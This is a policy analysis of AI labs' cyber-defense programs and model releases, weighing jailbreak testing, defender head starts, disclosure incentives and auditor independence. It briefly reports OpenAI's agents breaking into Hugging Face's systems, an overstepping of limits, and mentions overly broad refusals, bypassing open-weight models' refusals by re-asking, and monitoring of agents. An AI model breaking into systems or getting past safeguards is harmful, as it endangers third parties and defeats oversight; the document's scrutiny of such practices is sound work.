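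Anthropic cited several tests as evidence that this would be hard. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent harmful cyber requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, Britain's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic conceded that probably nobody can prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely, and began keeping records of all traffic for 30 days to help catch them.

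Seven testers working eight hours a day could complete a thousand hours of testing in 18 days, so Anthropic could have done the whole test after its May statement. A criminal group that expected to profit could spend much longer. Three days after the release, a jailbreak reported by Amazon led the government to impose export controls on the model. The public doesn't know how much the jailbreak unlocked, so it doesn't prove that the safeguards had failed, but it is awkward for Anthropic, which had just called them robust.

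The two statements don't contradict each other. The safeguards could have been nearly ready in May, when Anthropic was already looking forward to a general release "in the near future". But Anthropic had not announced what test they had to pass, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards had reached a fixed standard or Anthropic had settled for a lower one. Anthropic admitted that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could", and that it accepted overly broad blocking to do so. The overly broad blocking is some evidence against a lowered standard, since a company that cared only about sales would have been reluctant to annoy customers by blocking harmless requests.

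### Astra and the order of access

OpenAI's Daybreak had been running for 115 days when the company began rolling out GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September. But defenders had been using earlier models during that time, so they had a head start with OpenAI's security tools but not with Astra.

OpenAI gave its first public warning on 7 August, writing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, the higher of its two risk levels. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also stated the head-start principle, that models like this should help defenders find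 and fix flaws before attackers do.

The release did not follow that order. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and explained that a small group of testers would be the first to use the model for advanced security work. Daybreak Blue members would follow after launch. Most defenders would therefore get Astra's stronger security abilities only after ordinary customers had begun using the restricted version. OpenAI called helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach", but it justified the release by its belief that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, lists seven things to know about the launch's safety, including jailbreak resistance, the model's alignment and monitoring of its actions, but not defender access.

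Defender access therefore accompanied the release and was not a condition of it. OpenAI's written policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), doesn't appear to make it a condition either. An internal advisory group recommends deployment if it is confident in the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. Limiting a model to trusted users is one safeguard that the group may consider. That safeguard could justify giving Daybreak's members a more permissive model, but not giving everyone the ordinary one. For models at the lower level, High, OpenAI also promises to "contribute towards" better tools and policies for cyberdefence, but it sets no amount or deadline and doesn't mention how many flaws defenders should have fixed.

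The framework is stricter about Critical models, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not done so in 2025, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In September it said the safeguards must stop malicious users and also prevent the model from causing harm on its own initiative. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, but didn't say what score Astra had needed. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers to catch requests that get past the model's own refusals, about one in twelve in these tests.

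OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened these protections, which suggests that the safeguards were a real constraint. It is less clear who judged them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted in *The Defender’s Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in late July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI had not said who now approved its capability assessments.

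The $1 billion commitment to frontline defenders can't have been a condition of release either. OpenAI announced it on 3 September, the day it released Astra, and intended recipients to use the support over the following six months, so most of the help would arrive after the release. OpenAI could answer that Astra's safeguards made the release safe, and that utilities mainly need protection from other developers' models. In the announcement, OpenAI warns about increasingly capable models around the world and doesn't name Astra, which supports this reading. But if that is OpenAI's view, the program responds to a general threat and adds little to the case for releasing Astra.

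### Computing capacity, price and competition

A developer may also hold back a model because it doesn't yet have the computing capacity to serve everyone. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected more demand than it could reliably meet, so it included the model in subscription plans only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to pay for their usage until Anthropic had enough capacity. The shortage may well have been worse in April. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was priced higher because it was expensive to run, Anthropic couldn't have offered it widely anyway, and gave up less by holding it back than people assumed.

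Limited computing capacity might explain why the public had to wait until June for a Mythos-class model, but not why the public version came without Mythos's cyber abilities. A company that was only short of computers could raise its price or limit each customer's use, as Anthropic did in June. It would have no reason to choose customers for their role in defending software, or to block security questions from paying customers. Anthropic still had separate tiers of cyber access in October, four months after the general release.

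The price could also reflect scarcity, because buyers had nowhere else to get Mythos Preview. Anthropic's advantage was shrinking by May, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos Preview on several tests. Each month that Anthropic waited, customers who wanted the best coding model had more reason to go to OpenAI. Competition therefore plausibly explains why Anthropic hurried in June, and why it released a model that blocked too much rather than wait for more precise safeguards.

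OpenAI's preference for broad access also suited its commercial interests, since a rival had just restricted its best model to a few organisations. Neither company's safety argument is wrong just because it serves a commercial interest, but that interest makes a decision to restrict or release a model weak evidence of how dangerous release would be at the time.

### How soon would rivals catch up?

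OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of a developer holding back a model while others caught up. That February, worried about fake text, OpenAI published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers at Brown University had published their own copy of about the same size, so rivals had caught up in roughly six months. But readers couldn't install a patch against fake text, so the delay gave defenders less to do than Glasswing did. OpenAI also couldn't have withdrawn GPT-2 after publishing its weights, whereas Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 in June.

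AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best estimate of the lag in cyber skills, at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from narrow security tasks and the upper one from simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack. On those networks, GLM‑5.2, released in June, only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI is less confident in the upper figure because it has fewer networks than tasks to test models on.

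If that lag is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early August and early November. Fable 5 came out in June, two to five months earlier. The real date could be later, since AISI is cautious about applying the estimate to Mythos Preview. Either way, Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back well beyond June before an open-weight equivalent without safeguards made the delay pointless.

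GPT‑5.5 had nearly caught up much earlier, but it came with its own safeguards. The argument holds only if attackers can freely use a rival's model, because otherwise one developer's restraint still makes a difference. Open-weight models meet that condition. DeepSeek's V4‑Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got round this by asking again. GLM‑5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with V4‑Pro, although V4‑Pro didn't get as far.

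AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which is a sound argument for programs like Glasswing and Daybreak. But by 2 November, almost seven months after the Glasswing launch, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Going by the public figures, which leave out most of the partners' own repairs, defenders would not have finished even if open-weight models had taken the full seven months to catch up.

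A public release may also help rivals catch up sooner. Anthropic restricts attempts to train other models on Fable 5's answers, partly because someone could then release a model with similar abilities and no safeguards. If some attempts succeed, the release shortens the time that the program is meant to give defenders to prepare. A developer therefore can't treat its rivals' progress as independent of its own decisions.

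The appeal to rivals would also apply to every later model for as long as any competitor remained. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He rightly warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Conditions that outsiders could check

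The justification can be checked only if the developer states before release what each premise requires and lets others measure the result afterwards. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Premise | Condition announced beforehand | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders go first | At least 120 days with this model, for a stated number of organisations | When they actually received access |
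| They fix enough | Maintainers have patched 80% of a fixed list of serious flaws, and most users have installed the fixes | The share patched and installed on release day |
| Safeguards hold | A named outside body finds no universal jailbreak in a month of testing | Jailbreaks found in the first 90 days, and how long each stayed open |
| Rivals are close | Independent tests show that an unguarded model is nearly as capable | Whether one reached that level when expected |

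Different release conditions would have led to different outcomes in June. A patching target of 80% would almost certainly have stopped the release of Fable 5, and a requirement that AISI complete a month of testing would probably have delayed it. A requirement of 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak in a bug bounty would not have delayed it. A developer that chooses its condition after seeing the results can therefore nearly always find one it has met.

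Patching targets have two drawbacks. A few slow maintainers could delay the release of a model that is useful for many other things, and a developer could meet the target more easily by reporting fewer flaws. Counting only serious flaws in widely used software would reduce the first problem, and setting the list of flaws in advance would deal with the second. If the safeguards are very good, a developer could reasonably drop the patching target, but it should then stop citing the head start as a reason for release.

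A developer might also object that it can't bind itself while its competitors remain free. OpenAI's framework contains a partial answer. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. OpenAI would still judge most of this itself, but outsiders could check whether it had announced the change and whether the rival's model was as dangerous as OpenAI claimed. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it explained in September why it was releasing Astra.

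## What a credible program would publish

Evidence about a program is informative when a program with little substance would struggle to produce it. To update the odds that a program is substantial, Bayes' rule multiplies them by the chance that a substantial program would produce the evidence, divided by the chance that one with little substance would.

Suppose a reader thinks a program is equally likely to be substantial or thin. If 95% of substantial programs and 90% of thin ones could show a page of partner logos, seeing the logos raises the probability that the program is substantial from 50% to only 51%. If 70% of substantial programs but only 5% of thin ones could show a list of a hundred serious flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed, seeing the list raises the probability from 50% to 93%. If the reader asks for the list and doesn't get it, the probability falls to 24%. These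 percentages are only illustrative.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

| Evidence | What a thin program would need to produce it | How informative |
|---|---|---|
| Partner logos | A product that other companies want | Hardly at all |
| Testimonials | A partner with a reason to be polite | Slightly |
| Candidate totals | More computing time | Slightly |
| Severity ratings from the model | A model that overrates flaws | Slightly |
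| Scores on planted flaws | Flaws that are easy to find | Moderately, or more if outsiders plant them |
| Patches that maintainers accepted | Real flaws, though perhaps minor ones | Moderately |
| Serious flaws that maintainers confirmed and fixed | Maintainers who agree that the flaws are serious | Very |
| An outside audit with freedom to publish | An auditor who misses the problem | Very |

A testimonial can offer very little evidence. In August, OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* quoted an executive at Akamai, which delivers websites and sells security services. He was "encouraged by the early capabilities" of GPT‑5.5 and "excited to evaluate" how Akamai might use it, which suggests that the company had not yet used it for much. A later version of the page, OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, describes what 16 partners do with the models but does not give the number of flaws any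 of them found or fixed.

The most valuable single fix would be for a flaw that attackers were about to use. Google says Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, found one in 2025. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* describes it as a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that Google said only attackers knew about. The flaw has a CVE, so outsiders can confirm that it existed, but they can't confirm that attackers knew about it because that claim depends on Google's private intelligence.

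### Why firms publish half the story

In *Greenwash*, the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell define greenwashing as publishing good results without fully disclosing bad ones, to create an overly positive image. Their example is a federal program in which American electricity companies voluntarily reported their greenhouse gas emissions. A company could report on its successful projects and leave out its total emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported cuts while their emissions rose, and companies outside the program reduced theirs. An AI developer could do the same by reporting only on projects where its patches went well.

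In their model, a firm has two projects, each of which succeeds or fails. The firm may not know a result yet, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing result is a hidden failure. The interesting case is a firm that knows it has had one success and one failure. Count a success as worth 1 to its reputation and a failure as worth 0, and let q be the chance, in outsiders' eyes, that an unreported result was a success. The firm has three options:

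- Publishing both results is worth 1.
- Publishing only the success is worth 1 + q − k, where k is the average penalty that critics impose for hiding the failure.
- Publishing nothing is worth 2q.

This simplified version holds q fixed, whereas in the full model it also depends on what outsiders expect the firm to do.

| | Distrusted firm (q = 0.3) | Trusted firm (q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish both results | 1.0 | 1.0 |
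| Publish only the success, with no penalty | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Publish only the success, with a penalty of 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Publish nothing | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Both firms hide the failure if there is no penalty. A penalty leads the distrusted firm to publish everything and the trusted firm to publish nothing, because people already assume the trusted firm is doing well. The same reasoning underlies Lyon and Maxwell's more general result that pressure from critics can make some firms disclose less.

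In the model, a firm is penalized for hiding failures, but much of the criticism of Anthropic concerned failures it had published itself, such as the small share of its findings that maintainers had fixed. Suppose that publishing a failure also lowers the distrusted firm's payoff by 0.5. Its payoff from publishing everything is then 0.5, less than from hiding the failure (0.8) or saying nothing (0.6). A developer without a ledger could read the coverage of Anthropic's and reasonably decide not to start one. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI, Google or Microsoft made that decision, and they may see little benefit in the work. But critics who want more data should judge a developer more harshly for withholding a number than for publishing a bad one.

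Lyon and Maxwell also suggest making it obvious that a firm knows its own results, for example by encouraging it to adopt a formal system for measuring them. Suppose 80% of a firm's results are successes and it publishes only the successes it knows about. If outsiders think the firm knows half of its results, an unreported result still has a 67% chance of being a success. If they think it knows 90%, the chance falls to 29%, and they start to see silence as a bad sign.

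Readers should be more suspicious of a missing number when the developer clearly has it. OpenAI reports 1,885 findings and 661 patches from Patch the Planet. It evidently tracks individual findings, so it could probably say how many of the other 1,200 or so were false, duplicates or still waiting. Anthropic wrote in June that Glasswing's partners were using third parties to triage the model's findings, so many partners must also know how many were real.

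A firm can also publish failures selectively. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes companies that disclose relatively benign environmental harms, which makes them look transparent while masking their true performance. A developer could similarly admit to a few false alarms and leave out the serious flaws it found but never reported.

### Five criteria

The following conditions would be hard for a thin program to meet.

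1. **Results at every stage.** The developer publishes dated counts from first candidate to patch, including false, duplicate, withdrawn and unanswered findings. The counts cover both its own searches and those of participants.
2. **Severity set by maintainers.** Headline totals use the maintainer's rating wherever one exists and count unrated flaws separately.
3. **Reviewers at arm's length.** Somebody other than the developer chooses the reviewers. Their pay doesn't depend on what they find, they have no other significant business with the developer, and they can publish without its approval, apart from narrow redactions.
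4. **Published terms.** Anyone can read the rules on eligibility, price, permitted use, data, publicity and removal before applying.
5. **Commitments with dates.** Each promise has a deadline and a measurable result, and the developer later reports whether it kept the promise.

Anthropic (2026) already records separate severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer. If a firm changes its rating after Anthropic has published the fingerprint, the entry shows both ratings. This is good practice, but Anthropic's best-known totals still relied on the model's or the firms' ratings. The criterion is also less useful when the developer maintains the software, as Microsoft does with Windows and Google with Chrome. In those cases the rating comes from a company with an interest in promoting its own program, so an outsider should check a sample of the ratings.

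The terms on publicity and removal affect how much readers can trust what participants say. Praise is informative only if the participant could have published a complaint and kept its access. Glasswing's confidentiality clauses made it doubtful that participants could do so until Anthropic loosened the clauses in May.

Developers have published some of their other terms. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* gives unusually clear rules on data for CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing flaws. Google doesn't train its models on customers' code, it keeps session data for at most seven days, and a developer must approve every patch. The document is vaguer about who counts as a "trusted partner" and can therefore use CodeMender with Google's restricted security model.

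Morris reports in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that individual participants must pass Daybreak's identity checks and, since 1 September, use hardware security keys. But for partners, OpenAI wrote that safeguards "can include" logging, monitoring and defined limits on testing, depending on the work. A partner's customer can't tell from this which safeguards apply to its own systems.

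Anthropic published Glasswing's token prices at launch. When it added about 150 organisations in June, each had to pass a security check, according to IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*. Quartz (2026) reported that later places would go first to groups such as essential infrastructure providers and maintainers of critical open-source software. Listing these priorities helps, but the program should also publish its admission standard so that rejected applicants can tell why they failed.

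A disclosure deadline is useful only if everyone can calculate the same date from it. Garrity pointed out that Anthropic's disclosure policy seems to contradict itself. Anthropic promises to release details after 90 days or when a patch is released, whichever comes first, but also says it will generally wait 45 days after a patch. If a maintainer fixes a flaw on day 20, the first rule gives day 20 and the second gives day 65. The second rule may apply only to full technical details, which would remove the contradiction, but Anthropic should state this in the policy.

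OpenAI's $1 billion commitment runs for six months, so anyone can ask in March 2027 how much of it defenders used. When it introduced GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, OpenAI also promised to publish a system card, its version of a model card, but it set no deadline, so outsiders can't say when the card is overdue.

### What Google and Microsoft have published

Big Sleep is Google's closest equivalent to Anthropic's search of open-source code. In 2025 Google announced the first 20 flaws the tool found, in programs including FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick, and withheld the details under its usual disclosure procedures, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported that all 20 had the same repair priority but that their likely impact ranged from low to high.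 Google's *A summer of security* directs readers to a public tracker of every Big Sleep flaw the company has disclosed. Outsiders can use the tracker to check the tool's successes, but because it lists only disclosed flaws, they can't tell how many of Big Sleep's suspected flaws weren't real.

The best public figure for CodeMender is an old one from its development, when Google contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months (The Hacker News, 2025). In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain that CodeMender now writes fixes for some of the memory flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds. Google's engineers review each fix during the trial period, projects can opt out, and Google sends nothing to projects that ban AI-written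 code. These rules should spare maintainers a lot of work, but Kilian and Ingram don't say how many fixes maintainers had received or accepted.

Google's largest number is the 1,072 security bugs fixed in Chrome versions 149 and 150 together, more than in the previous 23 versions combined (*Stronger with every update*, 2026). Google credits AI with much of the increase but doesn't say how many of the bugs Big Sleep or any other tool found. It also says that Big Sleep and CodeMender stopped more than 20 new flaws, one of them critical, from reaching users in May. Flaws caught before release don't normally receive a CVE, so a comparison based on CVEs would leave out this work, even though it may be more useful than finding the same flaws years later.

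Microsoft's evidence for MDASH is narrower. Besides the 16 Windows flaws, Microsoft reported that MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a private test, with no false positives. Like DARPA's contest, this test shows how many flaws the system missed, but outsiders can't judge how hard the flaws were to find because the test was private. Microsoft and GitHub did report counts at several stages of their small pilot on open-source projects, from raw findings to fixes.

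Microsoft has said little about how much MDASH contributes to its record monthly updates. TechRound (2026) reported in May that companies could expect wider access to MDASH in June. On 2 June, Microsoft (2026) promoted MDASH at its annual developer conference as one of its products for securing code. GeekWire's *Microsoft’s multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic’s Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* noted that Microsoft has faced persistent criticism over security lapses. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company with that reputation has the most to gain from publishing its full results, as long as critics don't punish it for that.

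The table compares all four developers on the five criteria. The comparison is imperfect because Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender are tools, while its program for giving defenders access to its restricted model is Fairwind.

| Criterion | Glasswing | Daybreak | Big Sleep and CodeMender | MDASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results at every stage | Mostly, for Anthropic's own search; little for partners (Anthropic) | Partly: findings and patches, but no failures (OpenAI) | Partly: disclosed flaws (Google) and an early count of fixes (The Hacker News) | Partly: 16 Windows flaws (Microsoft) and a small pilot |
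| Severity set by maintainers | Partly: shown where it exists, but rarely used in headlines (Anthropic) | None found in the published results (OpenAI) | Partly: impact ratings for the first 20 flaws (iTnews) | Yes, but Microsoft is the maintainer (Microsoft) |
| Reviewers at arm's length | No: outside firms, but no terms found (Anthropic) | No: OpenAI supports the reviewing firm's work (OpenAI) | No: Google's engineers review patches (Kilian and Ingram) | None found |
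| Published terms | Partly: price (Anthropic) and a security check (IT Brew) | Partly: identity checks and security keys (Morris) | Partly: clear on data, vague on eligibility (Google Cloud) | Partly: access by private preview (TechRound) |
| Commitments with dates | Partly: disclosure deadlines with broad exceptions (Anthropic) | Partly: $1 billion over six months (OpenAI) | Partly: wider access to the restricted model, with no date (Google Cloud) | Partly: wider access expected in June (TechRound) |

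Anthropic does best on results and severity, mainly because it keeps a ledger. Independent review is the weakest area for every developer.

### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic's claim that most of its reviewed findings are real depends on six outside firms, which it lists on its dashboard. In its May update, Anthropic called them "independent security research firms" and acknowledged that its own staff had assessed a small number of the findings. Carlini and colleagues described the reviewers as contractors, so Anthropic presumably chooses and pays them. No public document has turned up that shows how their pay is set or whether they could publish a disagreement with Anthropic.

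The firms are independent in that they are separate companies. They may also be scrupulous, and maintainers would eventually notice if the firms kept approving invalid findings. Maintainers are less likely to notice subtler problems, such as a firm giving Claude the benefit of the doubt on severity. They never see the findings the firms reject, so outsiders can't tell whether those rejections were right.

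Anthropic could test its reviewers fairly cheaply. It could ask an organisation such as the Linux Foundation to draw 300 reviewed findings at random and choose a second firm, which would check them without seeing the first verdicts. The first firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, and a similar result from the second firm would have a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. At half a day per finding, the check would take two people about 15 weeks. Anthropic could also slip findings it knows to be false into the firms' normal work to measure how often they wrongly confirm one.

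In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside experts work inside their companies, but these evaluators seem unlikely to cover the cyber-defense programs soon. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first detailed arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates risks from AI, have offices at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly.

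Those rights would suit an audit of Glasswing well. But METR can't see customer data, and Glasswing's partners are customers, so METR may not be able to see their findings. The reviews METR published in October and November covered automated AI research, misaligned behaviour and OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Anthropic's other evaluators also have different subjects. SecureBio is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, and Faculty will test models, including whether they behave as intended.

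Embedded evaluators aren't necessarily free to publish either. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

Some evaluators also have commercial ties to the developers they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, which owns Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is also a partner in Daybreak, so it would have a conflict of interest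 in reviewing either OpenAI's or Anthropic's cyber-defense program.

Security professionals disagreed about the METR arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and contrasted the arrangement with large banks, which get whole teams of resident examiners. His objection is weaker for a vulnerability program, which is much smaller than a laboratory and leaves records that an auditor can sample. Two people, one each from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

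### What can stay private

Developers have two good objections to publishing everything, but both apply only to some of the information. Details of an unpatched flaw help attackers, and partners may refuse to join if the public will see how many flaws their products contain.

| Information | How to publish it |
|---|---|
| Terms of access, reviewers' terms and total counts | At once |
| The affected project and the details of a flaw | After a fix and enough time for users to install it |
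| Partners' confirmed findings and fixes | As a total across many partners |
| Flaws in private code and records of how partners used the model | Only to an auditor, who publishes conclusions |

Delaying publication is safest when the delay starts on the date users can install a fix. Google notes that attackers can see Chrome fixes in its public code weeks before most users receive them. The fingerprints in Anthropic's ledger make such delays less of a problem for outsiders.

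Combined totals can reveal a single partner's results. If partners' combined findings rise from 9,000 to 9,700 in the month when one bank joins, readers may guess that the bank has about 700. A developer can prevent this by reporting every three months and adding new partners in groups. Partners should be free to publish their own results, as Mozilla did with Firefox.

Some claims are suitable only for an auditor to check, such as OpenAI's claim of 400 flaws in the kernel of an unnamed operating system. An auditor could examine a sample, ask the maintainer how many flaws it had confirmed, and publish the confirmed share without naming the system.

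METR already works this way on other subjects. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR itself. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each place where a conclusion depends on evidence that the public can't see. Readers still have to trust the auditor, but that is easier when the auditor has nothing to sell and can say what the company refused to show it.

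### Legal limits on exaggeration

American regulators use the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about AI, and have penalised several companies for it. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investments, settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. That September the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, announced a settlement in which DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The company had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

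Claims about defender-first programs are harder to challenge, because a developer that announces thousands of flaws usually has some record to support the number. People are more often misled by the context that the developer leaves out. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that private investors can't sue over pure silence under the part of the main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements. They can sue over half-truths, which are statements that mislead by omitting something important. Anthropic, now a listed company, may therefore take a greater legal risk by publishing a flattering total than by publishing nothing. Like the critics in Lyon and Maxwell's model, the law discourages exaggeration but may also encourage silence.

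Consumer law has a different weakness, which is that most people who depend on open-source software never bought anything from the developer that claims to have secured it. They have little reason to complain and may never learn that the claim was false. The FTC has opened an industry-wide probe into AI laboratories, according to Tom's Guide, but even a successful case over a false claim would not oblige other developers to publish their results. A law could require every large developer to publish the same counts, and publishing nothing would then no longer be the safest choice.
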